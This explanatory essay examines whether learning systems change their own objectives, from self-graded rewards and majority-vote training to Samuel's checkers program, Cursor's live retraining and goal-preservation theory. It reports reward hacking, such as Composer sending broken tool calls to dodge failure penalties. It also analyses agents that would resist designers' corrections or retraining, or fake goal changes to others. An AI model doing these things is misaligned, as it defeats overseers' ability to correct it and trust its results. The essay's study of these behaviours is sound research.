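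The 0.92 figure overstates the effect of the reward, because grades on summaries also exceeded external scores by about 0.55 in the Honest condition. This may be partly because the external score, ROUGE, counts overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. The link to reward accounts for both the remaining 0.37 or so and the drop in summary quality. Africa and Ting acknowledge that the experiment covers only two fairly small models and one simple kind of manipulation.

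The objective stayed the same throughout the Selfgrade runs. Africa and Ting set the reward equal to the grade in the first round, and it still equaled the grade in round 500. Training changed the model's parameters until it scored almost perfectly on that objective. The runs also differ from cases where an agent edits a scorer it was not meant to touch, because the designers asked the model for the grade.

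### Majority vote as a reward

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, describes a self-made reward that is harder to inflate in a single answer. The model answers the same question many times, and the program uses the most common answer as the label. Answers that match the label earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The program then updates the model's parameters to increase the reward and uses the updated model's answers to choose new labels. In the main experiments, the program used 64 answers to choose each label and trained on 32 of them.

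Suppose a model answers "What is 7 × 8?" ten times, and says 54 five times, 56 four times and 58 once. The most common answer, 54, becomes the label. Each 54 gets a reward of 1 and the other answers get 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and the accuracy is 0.4. Training on this question alone makes 54 more likely. Once all ten answers are 54, the average reward has risen to 1 and the accuracy has fallen to 0. A model that always said 56 would also get an average reward of 1, because the reward measures only whether the model's answers agree with each other. A model that answered every exam question with 0 would therefore get full reward, even though it would be right only on questions whose answer is 0.

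The objective in this example can also change. If 56 got five votes in the next batch and 54 got four, the rewards for the two answers would swap. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how often each question's label changes over recent steps, as one of several signs of trouble. The voting rule and the code that extracts an answer from the text stay fixed, and people wrote both.

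Despite this weakness, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% in early results. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on one of them, the science test GPQA, fell slightly. The model trained on the same questions that Zuo and colleagues then used to score it, but without the correct answers. Training and operation are hard to separate here because both the parameters and the labels change while the model works on the questions that people want answered.

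Trained models even became more accurate than the majority vote of the original model. This is puzzling if one considers a single question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Training should then make the model more consistent, but not turn a wrong majority into a right one.

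Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the puzzle by looking at many questions together. Each model update combines the slopes from a batch of questions, which all act on the same parameters. In their measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch. Wrong labels therefore do little harm if they push the parameters in unrelated directions, because their pushes mostly cancel, while those from correct labels share a direction and add up.

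The average update can keep its direction even when many rewards are wrong. Suppose someone flips each reward at random with probability 0.3. A correct answer then earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.3. The correct answer's advantage shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so the average update points the same way but is weaker. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that random flips at this rate preserved the direction. The direction was lost when they flipped the same fraction of rewards by a rule that picked the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones.

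The researchers compared updates from majority votes with updates from true labels on five models and found that the two pointed in the same direction on average, within measurement error. In one training batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, yet the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions. These results are for single updates, and over a full run the model trained on true labels still performed better.

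### Collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied longer runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three collections of mathematics problems, and repeated the training with true labels for comparison. Each step used 16 questions and 32 answers per question. They tested all the models on three sets of competition problems outside the training data. When training on two of the collections, majority voting roughly matched the best results with true labels.

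The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. On these, the self-trained model at first improved about as fast as the one trained with true labels, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then got much worse, while the other model kept improving. The self-trained model's reward jumped when its performance collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues read its outputs and found that it responded to every question with a string of nearly random text followed by the same final answer. They point out that the objective never rewarded correctness, so giving one answer to everything is among its best solutions.

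Other groups have found the same pattern. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained by majority vote worked through a problem correctly and then gave 0 as its final answer, because that was the answer in the other samples. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that long training on self-made rewards failed in every model tested except one specialised in mathematics. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence instead of a vote. These failures fit Wilson and colleagues' account, because answering 0 to everything is an error shared across all questions, and shared errors do not cancel.

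Collapse does not always happen. Accuracy held up when Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They attribute this to the model soon settling on one answer to each problem. All the samples for that problem then earn the same reward, so none is reinforced over the others and the updates stop. On DAPO, they delayed the collapse by using only the easiest third of the problems. They could also avoid it by stopping early, using true labels for 1% of the data to detect when accuracy had peaked. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses external tools to check answers, so that a popular wrong answer does not automatically become the label.

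The most informative remedy changed only the source of the labels. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every question, then used the winning answers as labels throughout training. Many of these labels would still have been wrong, but they no longer changed with the model. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. In this comparison, updating the labels during training brought no clear benefit and contributed to the instability, although Zuo and colleagues had argued that it helps because a better model casts better votes.

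The comparison also bears on whether objective change is real or just a way of describing a program. Both runs began with the same model and took their labels from majority votes, and their results differed because the labels changed in one of them. A critic can still accurately say that each run had a constant objective, which was to match the current majority in one and the stored answer in the other. But this objection is weaker here than it was for the Atari agents, whose constant objective was the game score, which the experimenters wanted to raise. The constant objective in the voting run was agreement among the model's own answers, which the experimenters wanted only as a sign of correctness, and the program had no measure of correctness.

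## The case that the objective stays with the designer

The constant voting rule and the Atari game score both support the view that the objective stays with the people who write the rules and judge the results. The basic definitions of reinforcement learning include a version of this view.

### Where the agent ends

In reinforcement learning, everything outside the agent is its environment, which returns a new situation and a reward after each action. By the standard convention, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore count as part of the environment, even though they are in its body. The reward calculation does too, even if it runs on the robot's own computer. Because the reward defines the task, the agent must not be able to change it at will.

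Suppose a robot collects empty cans. It earns a reward of 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The robot may know these numbers exactly and use them to decide when to recharge, but it cannot raise the reward for a can to 5. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. Similarly, a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

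Under this convention an agent cannot change its objective at will, because anything it could change at will would not count as the reward. But this is a rule for setting up a problem, and a real machine may not fit it. If the robot could open the file that stores the 1 and change that number to a 5, its engineers would have drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

Engineers also have some freedom in where they draw the boundary between agent and environment. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that a pre-processing step can be treated as part of either one, and that value functions, which predict future reward, differ between the two versions. Jiang is concerned with theoretical guarantees for learning algorithms, but the point also applies to rewards. DQN, the hand-designed algorithm in Gaspard's comparison, originally learned Atari games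 from a simplified score, in which every increase counted as +1 and every decrease as −1. Suppose one way of playing earns 100 points at once, and another earns 10 points three times. If the simplification belongs to the environment, the second way earns more reward, by 3 to 1. If it belongs to the agent, the reward is the raw points and the first way earns more, by 100 to 30. The code is the same in both cases. People wrote the simplification and DQN cannot alter it, which is all the second view requires, wherever the boundary is drawn.

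### A cost that training cannot reach

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design in which learning cannot change one function. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules, including a world model that predicts the effects of actions and an actor that proposes them. A cost module produces a single number for the agent's discomfort, which the actor tries to keep low. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and untrainable, and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a built-in constraint. The other part, the critic, learns to predict the future intrinsic cost.

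Suppose a robot can cross a wet floor or take a detour. The critic predicts a later cost of 5 for the wet floor, because of falls, and 2 for the detour, because of wasted energy, so the actor chooses the detour. If a few crossings then go well, training might lower the prediction for the wet floor to 1, and the actor would choose the wet floor instead. The function that the actor minimises now ranks the two routes differently, but the cost of a fall is unchanged. Proponents of the second view can therefore describe many apparent changes of objective precisely, as improvements in the program's prediction of a fixed quantity.

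LeCun (2022) adds in slides that the critic is configurable and implements subgoals, so the working objective could also differ from task to task. The intrinsic cost is inside the agent, whereas reward is conventionally outside it. Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, quotes LeCun's position paper on machines that act on "intrinsic objectives" rather than "external rewards". In both approaches, learning still should not be able to alter the function that defines the task.

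LeCun's design was a proposal, and Meta AI said some details, including the training of the critic, were still to be settled. A fixed cost can also be wrong. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost module. This objection doesn't dispute that the objective would be the designers' own, but questions whether they can specify a good one.

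### The argument from a fixed rule

Many programs have no separate module for a fixed cost, so the second view needs a more general argument. Let Jₜ be the working objective at step t, and Dₜ the data that arrives at that step. The next working objective is

Jₜ₊₁ = F(Jₜ, Dₜ)

where F is a rule that the designer wrote. The designer also chooses a final test, T, for judging the result. Running the program changes J but leaves F and T alone, so the designer's choice has not changed. In guided local search, for example, F is the rule for adding penalties and T is the length of the tour.

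Supporters of the first view tend not to mention that changing J partway through a run may make no difference to where the program ends up, while changing T can make a large one. In the small meta-gradient example, w settles at 2 wherever the learned target starts, but it settles at 3 if the designer writes 3 into the outer loss. T may therefore be more useful than J for predicting the end of a long run, though J is the one to use for predicting the program's next step.

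The difficulty is that a constant F can be found for any program, because every program follows some fixed rule. Suppose a coding mistake makes a delivery program look for the shortest route before noon and the longest route after noon. Its working objective reverses, but F could be the rule "minimise length before noon and maximise it afterwards", which stays the same all day. A constant F can also be found for an agent that deletes its objective and writes a new one, because the code that led it to do so was a fixed rule too. Random choices make no difference, since the random numbers can count as data. If a constant F were enough to keep an objective constant, no program could ever change its objective. The second view would then be true by definition and would give no information about any particular program.

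F turns one objective into another but does not rank two delivery routes, so it is a mistake to treat it as an objective. T does rank them, and a version of the argument that relies only on T still holds. On this version, the objective stays with the designer if some criterion ranks the finished results, the program or a person actually uses that criterion to accept or reject them, and no step of the program rewrites it. The second condition rules out criteria that a critic invents afterwards, such as a preference for short routes in the morning and long ones in the afternoon.

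This version can be false, so it is worth testing. Guided local search meets its condition through the length of the tour, and the Atari agents meet it through the game score. The faulty delivery program does not meet it unless someone at the company checks the afternoon routes. The majority-vote run is borderline, because it meets the condition only if people test the model against true answers and act on the results, as Shafayat and colleagues did to decide when to stop training.

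The surviving version is also weaker than the original argument. It concerns who judges the results and allows any number of changes to the function that guides the program's next step, so a supporter of the first view could accept all of it.

### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's checkers program shows why fixing one part of a function isn't enough if the program can revise the rest. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reports that a computer can learn to play better than its programmer after 8 or 10 hours of play. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction, and a list of features that might matter, but he didn't specify how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad.

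The program chooses a move by looking ahead, normally at least three moves, and scoring the boards it could reach. It assumes the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the program, and works backwards to find its own best move. The score is a weighted sum of terms, and Samuel calls this sum a polynomial. Each term compares the two sides in one respect, such as how freely their pieces can move.

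In Samuel's checkers program, the term for piece advantage compares the number of pieces on each side, counting two kings as worth three ordinary pieces. The program computes this term separately and never alters it. Samuel describes its sign as "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If he had reversed the sign, the program would have tried to give its pieces away, and learning would only have made it better at doing so.

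The program could revise the rest of the sum. It had 38 other terms, with 16 in use at any time and 22 in reserve. In self-play it acted as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta used the same formula for a whole game, while Alpha revised its formula as it played:

1. Alpha saves its score for the current board.
2. At its next turn, it looks ahead and works out a new score from the boards it expects to reach.
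3. It subtracts the old score from the new one. If the result is positive, the old score was probably too low, so the terms that raised it deserve more weight and the terms that lowered it deserve less.
4. It keeps a record of how well the sign of each term agrees with the sign of this difference, and uses the record to set the weights.
5. It gives a mark to the term with the weakest record. A term with eight marks goes to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top of that list replaces it.

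If Alpha won a game, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark. After three black marks, the program set the leading term's weight to zero, to force Alpha away from a formula that wasn't working.

During the first 28 games, the program discarded 29 different terms from its formula, most of them twice. At least 20 terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel then slowed the replacement of terms from one every 8 moves to one every 32, and made several other changes. Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the first series. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from receiving new formulas during part of the second series.

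These revisions could change which of two boards the program ranked higher, so the function that guided each move did change. Samuel's description of the formula still fits the second view. He regarded the terms with small weights as intermediate goals, which show whether the program is on course to improve the terms with larger weights. The adjustable terms therefore serve much the same purpose as the critic in LeCun's design, and piece advantage resembles the intrinsic cost.

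The learning rule in Samuel's checkers program included no explicit reward for winning. It only adjusted the score of one board to match the scores of later boards, and a useless formula can do that perfectly. Samuel warned in a footnote that the program might keep only terms unrelated to good play, such as the number of squares on the board. He believed that the fixed piece-advantage term prevented this, but reinforcement learning researchers have since pointed out that the other terms could cancel it.

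Let p be the piece advantage, with a fixed weight of 10, and let f be another term, with an adjustable weight w. The score is

V = 10p + wf

Suppose f always equals p. With w = 0, a board scores 20 when the program is two pieces ahead and −10 when it is one piece behind. With w = −10, every board scores 0. Each score then matches every later score, so the learning rule has nothing to correct. The program also has no basis for choosing one move over another, although the designer's weight of 10 is still in the formula.

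An exact cancellation in the real program would have required suitable terms and large enough weights, and Samuel capped the adjustable weights. The example therefore shows a gap in the method, but no one recorded such a cancellation. Alpha did have setbacks, and it lost five of the last seven games in the first series. Samuel thought the program could get stuck the way a local search can. Another possibility is that some of its formulas were consistent but had little to do with winning, and that resetting a weight moved the program away from them.

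The contest between Alpha and Beta gave the program some protection, because Alpha could not rewrite the results of games. A player that scores every board 0 should usually lose to one that counts pieces, so it would collect black marks. But if Beta had already received a useless formula, the contest would have compared two equally bad players. Samuel worried that Beta might adopt a poor formula after a lucky win by Alpha, and in the second series he required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta adopted its formula. He could also test Alpha without relying on the program's own scores, by comparing its choices with the moves of checkers masters in published games or by having it play against people.

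Samuel also supplied the list of terms, because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he replaced the weighted sum with signature tables, a different scoring method that he considered much superior. The 1959 program could not have made that change, since it could only adjust weights and choose terms from the list.

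### Frozen models and live retraining

Most language models in commercial products change less during use than Samuel's program did, because their parameters stay frozen. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, writes that most providers release a new model only every few months, although this is one company's description of its competitors. GitHub, for example, has shipped several major updates to the Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit. While a frozen model answers a request, no training is taking place, so it has no active training objective to change. The company may train the next version on a different objective, but its staff make that decision.

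Cursor, which makes a code editor, works differently. Its Tab model suggests edits as people type, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor uses people's responses to train the model, and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. In the simplified reward that Jain describes, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

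0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. To raise this threshold to 50%, the staff could change the rewards to 0.5 and −0.5. Training changes the model's parameters several times a day, but it would not change the rewards. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

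Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. The system collects users' responses, converts them into rewards and updates the model's parameters. Cursor tests each new version before releasing it. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

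Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files. Composer learned to send broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failure. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task one time in five. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken request brings no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken requests as negative examples. If a broken request also earns −1, an honest attempt has the higher expected reward.

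In the other case that Jackson and colleagues describe, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if this had continued. The staff noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward function.

In both cases training changed the model's behaviour, and people then corrected the training. For the broken requests they changed which examples counted, and for the clarifying questions they changed the reward function itself. The program did not change its own objective in either case. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same pattern in simulated training. When the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal instead of its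 other tools, the staff added rewards to discourage this.

A fixed formula can also produce behaviour that looks like a change of objective. Composer 2 works quickly on easy tasks and spends longer on hard ones, partly because of a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines measures of effort such as the number of words and tool calls the model uses, and k and q control the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 2, the formula simplifies to x/(1 + x). The first unit of effort then adds 0.5 to the penalty, while the tenth adds less than 0.01. The same formula therefore penalizes extra effort heavily on a task that needs one step and only slightly on a task that needs nine.

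The staff have also changed their own standards. Cursor regularly updates CursorBench, its internal collection of programming tasks. Tasks in the third version require changes to more than twice as many files and lines of code as those in earlier versions. This is consistent with the second view, which allows the objective to change as long as people change it.

Live retraining does make the designer's control depend on monitoring. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than in a simulation, and that a model must improve if it earns more of a reward that truly captures what users want. But the reward for edits did not fully capture what users wanted, and Composer was already exploiting the difference when the staff noticed. Cursor can report only the exploits it found. If nobody noticed an exploit, the reward would stay the same and each new version of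 the model would continue to train on that reward.

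## The case that a capable agent would keep its objective

Composer could not edit its own reward function, although Cursor's staff could. Several theorists have asked what an agent would do if it could change its own objective. They usually answer that an agent able to foresee the results would keep its current objective, because it could judge a new one only by the objective it already has.

Suppose an agent's goal is to make paperclips. If it keeps this goal, it will make 100 of them. If it switches to a goal that is always satisfied, it will have no reason to work and will make only the 5 that are already in the machine. The agent chooses while its goal is still to make paperclips, so it keeps that goal. It gives no weight to how satisfied it would be after switching, because it currently values only paperclips.

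### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied this reasoning to advanced AI in general. He calls goal preservation a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), his published lecture on the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books but then acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. It would then work against its original goal. An agent that can rewrite itself therefore has a reason to check how each rewrite affects its goal, and to record the goal clearly so that later versions can do the same.

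The argument assumes that the agent has consistent preferences. An agent that preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would drive in circles and waste its fuel. Other agents could exploit it by offering bets that it was bound to lose. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to find and remove such inconsistencies. According to a theorem from economics, an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. But an agent can behave that way without storing any function that it could protect. Omohundro expects a stored function because a clear record of the goal makes self-modification safer.

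He also describes three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for each moment its stored utility function is zero. The function might take up so much memory that the agent would gain by deleting parts it expects never to use. Or the agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show a rival the change to deter an attack. He doubts that the first two will matter much in practice.

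### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical machine that uses its current objective to test every rewrite of itself. One part of its initial program deals with the outside world, and another searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms about its hardware, its own program, its environment and its utility function. The proof searcher looks for replacement code and a proof that running it now would bring higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds both, the machine runs the code, which may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher.

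If the machine leaves its program alone, the search continues, so the value of leaving it alone includes any better rewrites the machine might find later. A proof that rewriting now is better therefore also shows that waiting would be worse. The machine may even replace its utility function and the theorem it tries to prove, but only if the new versions are "provably better according to the old ones". In the paperclip example, it would have to prove that switching leads to more than 100 paperclips, which it could never do with accurate axioms and sound rules of inference.

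The machine must prove that a rewrite is useful before making it. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the relevant kind that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may have to pass up rewrites that would have helped. If its axioms describe the environment wrongly, it could also prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber adds that in some environments the best course is to become "dumb" and repeat one rewarding action forever. The machine might then delete its proof searcher, removing the test for further changes.

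### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard proved a similar result without requiring the agent to search for proofs. At each step, his agent chooses an action and the policy that will choose its next action. It picks the combination with the highest expected utility by its current standard. If several combinations tie, it picks one that keeps its current policy.

Because of the rule about ties, this agent would replace its policy only if the replacement did strictly better after at least one possible observation. But the current policy already chooses the best available combination after every observation, so no replacement can do better. The proof also assumes that the agent discounts future utility at a constant rate and that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program.

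Hibbard justifies the rule about ties by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no improvement. That is reasonable, but the weakness is that an agent would also face a tie if it wrongly expected a harmful change to make no difference, and only the rule would stop it from making the change.

### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt and colleagues removed this rule in their 2016 paper and found that the outcome depends on how the agent values its future. In their model, the value of an action is

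E[u + γV]

where u is the utility of what happens next, V is the value of everything after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. E takes the average over what the agent thinks might happen. Two details of this formula can vary: which utility function the agent uses to judge the future, and which policy it expects to choose its later actions.

In the paperclip example, let the current utility function give 1 point per paperclip, and let the always-satisfied one give 1,000 points whatever happens. Ignoring the discount, the three kinds of agent in the paper would value the options as follows:

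| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later actions from | Keep | Switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its current policy | 100 | 1,000 | Switches |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | 100 | 5 | Keeps |

Theorem 14 states that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that always returns the maximum. Utilities in the model lie between 0 and 1, so with discount factor γ, a future can be worth at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. An agent that expected an average utility of 0.6 per step from honest chess would value that future at 6. The result holds even if the agent correctly predicts its later actions, so it could switch knowing that only 5 paperclips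 would follow. Everitt and colleagues say that, in the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score.

Under Theorem 15, an ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. It assumes that its current policy will choose its later actions even if it has just installed a different one, so it predicts 100 paperclips either way. If it broke the tie with a coin toss, it would make 52.5 paperclips on average. Everitt and colleagues expect this error in agents whose designers assumed that actions affect only the outside world. Hibbard's result also covers ignorant agents, because his tie-breaking rule would make them keep their policy.

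Under Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. At each step of the proof, the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so a new policy that would act worse after any possible observation has a lower expected value, and the agent does not adopt it. The theorem covers only situations that the agent can reach, so a policy could still contain bad instructions for situations that never arise.

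The theorem guarantees that the agent's choices stay the same, but the utility function that produces them can still change. A realistic agent could halve every number in its utility function, since its future self would still rank all outcomes the same way. Everitt and colleagues also concede that a realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because the realistic value of a policy is its expected utility under the original function. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent falsifying the inputs to that function, such as the reported result of a chess game.

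Goal preservation can cause problems, because a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its original utility function. It might also stop itself from learning. Suppose a realistic agent controlled the thermostat that shifts its target to suit the household, and its utility depended on keeping the room at 20°C. It would predict that residents who kept choosing 17°C would teach it a lower target, so it would turn the learning off. If its utility depended on the household's comfort instead, it would leave the learning on. Either description fits what the real thermostat does, but a planning agent would act differently depending on which one was its utility function.

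### When other agents can see the change

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström extend Omohundro's revenge example in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities like a person's.) They accept that an agent judges a new utility function by its old one, but argue that the new one will often score higher by that standard if other agents can see it and respond to it.

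Suppose people will turn off the paperclip agent after 5 paperclips unless it gives their welfare as much weight as paperclips. If it changes its utility function to do this and they can verify the change, it will make 50. By its original utility function, 50 is better than 5, so it makes the change. It cannot just promise to consider their welfare, because they know that it would break the promise once they could no longer turn it off.

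Bargaining can have the same effect. Two agents must agree on how to split $100, or both get nothing. If one visibly gives itself a utility function that makes any share below $80 a disaster, the other will probably accept $20. But if both do this, they get nothing.

Theorem 16 doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the agent's observations cannot depend on how it has modified itself. Hibbard excludes them by assuming that the environment cannot read the agent's program. These assumptions may fail for an agent that people inspect or bargain with. Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than all others to have little reason to change its goals. Agents in fierce competition, however, might give up almost all of their original goals.

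A series of such changes can even reverse a goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. A third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 40 of each product, while giving in would lead to 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips. At half a point per item, war is worth 40 and giving in is worth 100, so the former paperclip maker gives in and starts to oppose paperclips. It approved each change by the standard it held at the time, but it would have rejected the final result by its original standard. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could have prevented this by making its first change forbid any later change that it would reject under its original goal.

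They also point out that an agent would do better still if it could convince others that it had changed its objective when it had not. Other agents would therefore demand evidence that is hard to fake, and without it a real change would bring little benefit.

### Goals that develop with experience

Pei Wang, who designed a reasoning system called NARS, rejects the theorems' assumption that an agent can calculate the expected utility of its whole future. He argues that no real system could do this, because an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or time to work out everything that follows from its goals. NARS derives new goals from the ones it already has, using beliefs that experience may later overturn, and a derived goal can outlast the reason for it. Suppose a robot has the goal of keeping a floor clean. It learns that visitors bring in mud, so it adopts the goal of keeping the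 door shut. If visitors later start taking off their shoes, it may go on shutting the door. Its original instruction is unchanged, but it now also pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Wang therefore expects a system's motives to depend on its experience as well as its design. NARS is not a counterexample to the theorems, because it does not calculate expected utility in the way they assume.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, also expects advanced systems to revise their goals. He doubts that designers could prevent this by making part of the system unchangeable, because the adaptable parts would often find ways around it. He proposes metagoals, goals about how other goals should change. Some lead a system towards stable goals, while others allow continued change at a moderate pace.

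Goertzel's method for reaching stable goals relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Suppose a single number g, the weight a system gives to paperclips, describes its goals, and each revision replaces g with 0.5g + 0.3. A system that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, and one that starts at 0 moves to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. Each revision halves the distance between them, and both approach 0.6. The theorem guarantees such convergence whenever every revision shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least some fixed proportion. He applies the idea to probabilities over all the states an AI system might be in, though he only sketches the proofs.

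A realistic agent that cared only about paperclips would refuse the first revision, from 1 to 0.8, because accepting it would lead to fewer paperclips. Goertzel's proposal therefore works only if the metagoal is already part of what the system values. In his simplest version, the metagoal stays fixed, much like the ranking function in Gershman's design. In more flexible versions, the metagoal and the measure of how fast things are changing also change.

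### Successors with different goals

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a capable AI would have a reason not to improve itself, because the improved version might have different goals. On this argument, the original would have the same reason to avoid creating that version as people have to avoid creating a dangerous AI. People often assume instead that a capable AI would improve itself, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

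Copying the objective function into the successor would not solve the problem. If the function gives each system credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two would compete for metal. Even if they shared an objective function, they might learn different goals from it. The original might come to value bending wire because that earned its rewards, while the successor might discover casting and value that instead. The successor would make more paperclips and score higher on the shared objective, but the original would consider it a failure because it didn't bend wire.

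Salib supports this with an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening chests, which each required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers gave the agent twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Salib concludes that an AI may not know its own objective function, and may not care about it if it does.

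He expects AI systems to learn to recognise the risk of self-improvement first, to improve themselves second, and to control a successor's goals last. They would therefore pause at roughly human-level ability, if the decision were theirs. This forecast depends on his ranking of how hard the three problems are. It also has little bearing on systems whose developers decide when to retrain them.

### What ordinary learning systems lack

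The theorems describe an agent that has an explicit utility function and can choose whether to replace it. The realistic agent also predicts how a replacement would change its later actions, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume it knows this. The agent also finds the best possible policy, which no practical program can do except in simple problems.

Guided local search has an explicit objective function but does not evaluate whether to keep it. In the earlier example, adding a penalty led the search from a tour of length 20 to one of length 18, so changing the function improved the result even as measured by the original function. An agent that already acted optimally would not have been stuck at the longer tour, so it could not have gained this way. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect limited programs to keep their working objectives fixed, even if those programs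 could plan.

Reinforcement learning agents may be closer to the hedonistic agent than to the realistic one. Suppose the designers of a Q-learning agent have carelessly left its reward function within its reach. The agent expects a reward of 100 from ordinary work and 0 from editing the function. It tries the edit by chance, and the new function gives it a reward of 1,000. If each new experience moves its estimate halfway to the reward received, its estimate for editing rises to 500, and from then on it will prefer to edit. The agent learns from the new function's reward and never uses the old function to evaluate the edit.

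Language models fit the theorems poorly for a different reason. During training, gradient descent makes changes to a model's parameters that the model does not choose, and the trained model need not represent its loss. If a trained model did plan ahead and understand the effects of retraining, the arguments for goal preservation could apply to it. By Salib's reasoning, however, it would protect the goals it had learned, and might resist retraining that would lower its loss. The theory does not predict that systems without such foresight will keep their objectives, so the many programs that change theirs by rule are not evidence against it.

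## Whether rewriting code changes the objective

A program can rewrite much of its own code without changing its objective function, which usually takes up only a small part of that code. People who think that programs routinely change their own objectives often point to programs that rewrite their own code. Such programs are common, and some are older than the field of AI. In January 1948, IBM demonstrated a computer that could alter its own instructions.

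### Different instructions, same result

Programmers call code self-modifying if it alters its own instructions while it runs. When memory was scarce and machines were slow, this was a way to save both space and time. Suppose a program adds up the legs of a delivery route, which it reads from a file:

1. If the file is closed, open it.
2. Read the next leg.
3. Add its length to the total.
4. If any legs remain, go back to line 1.

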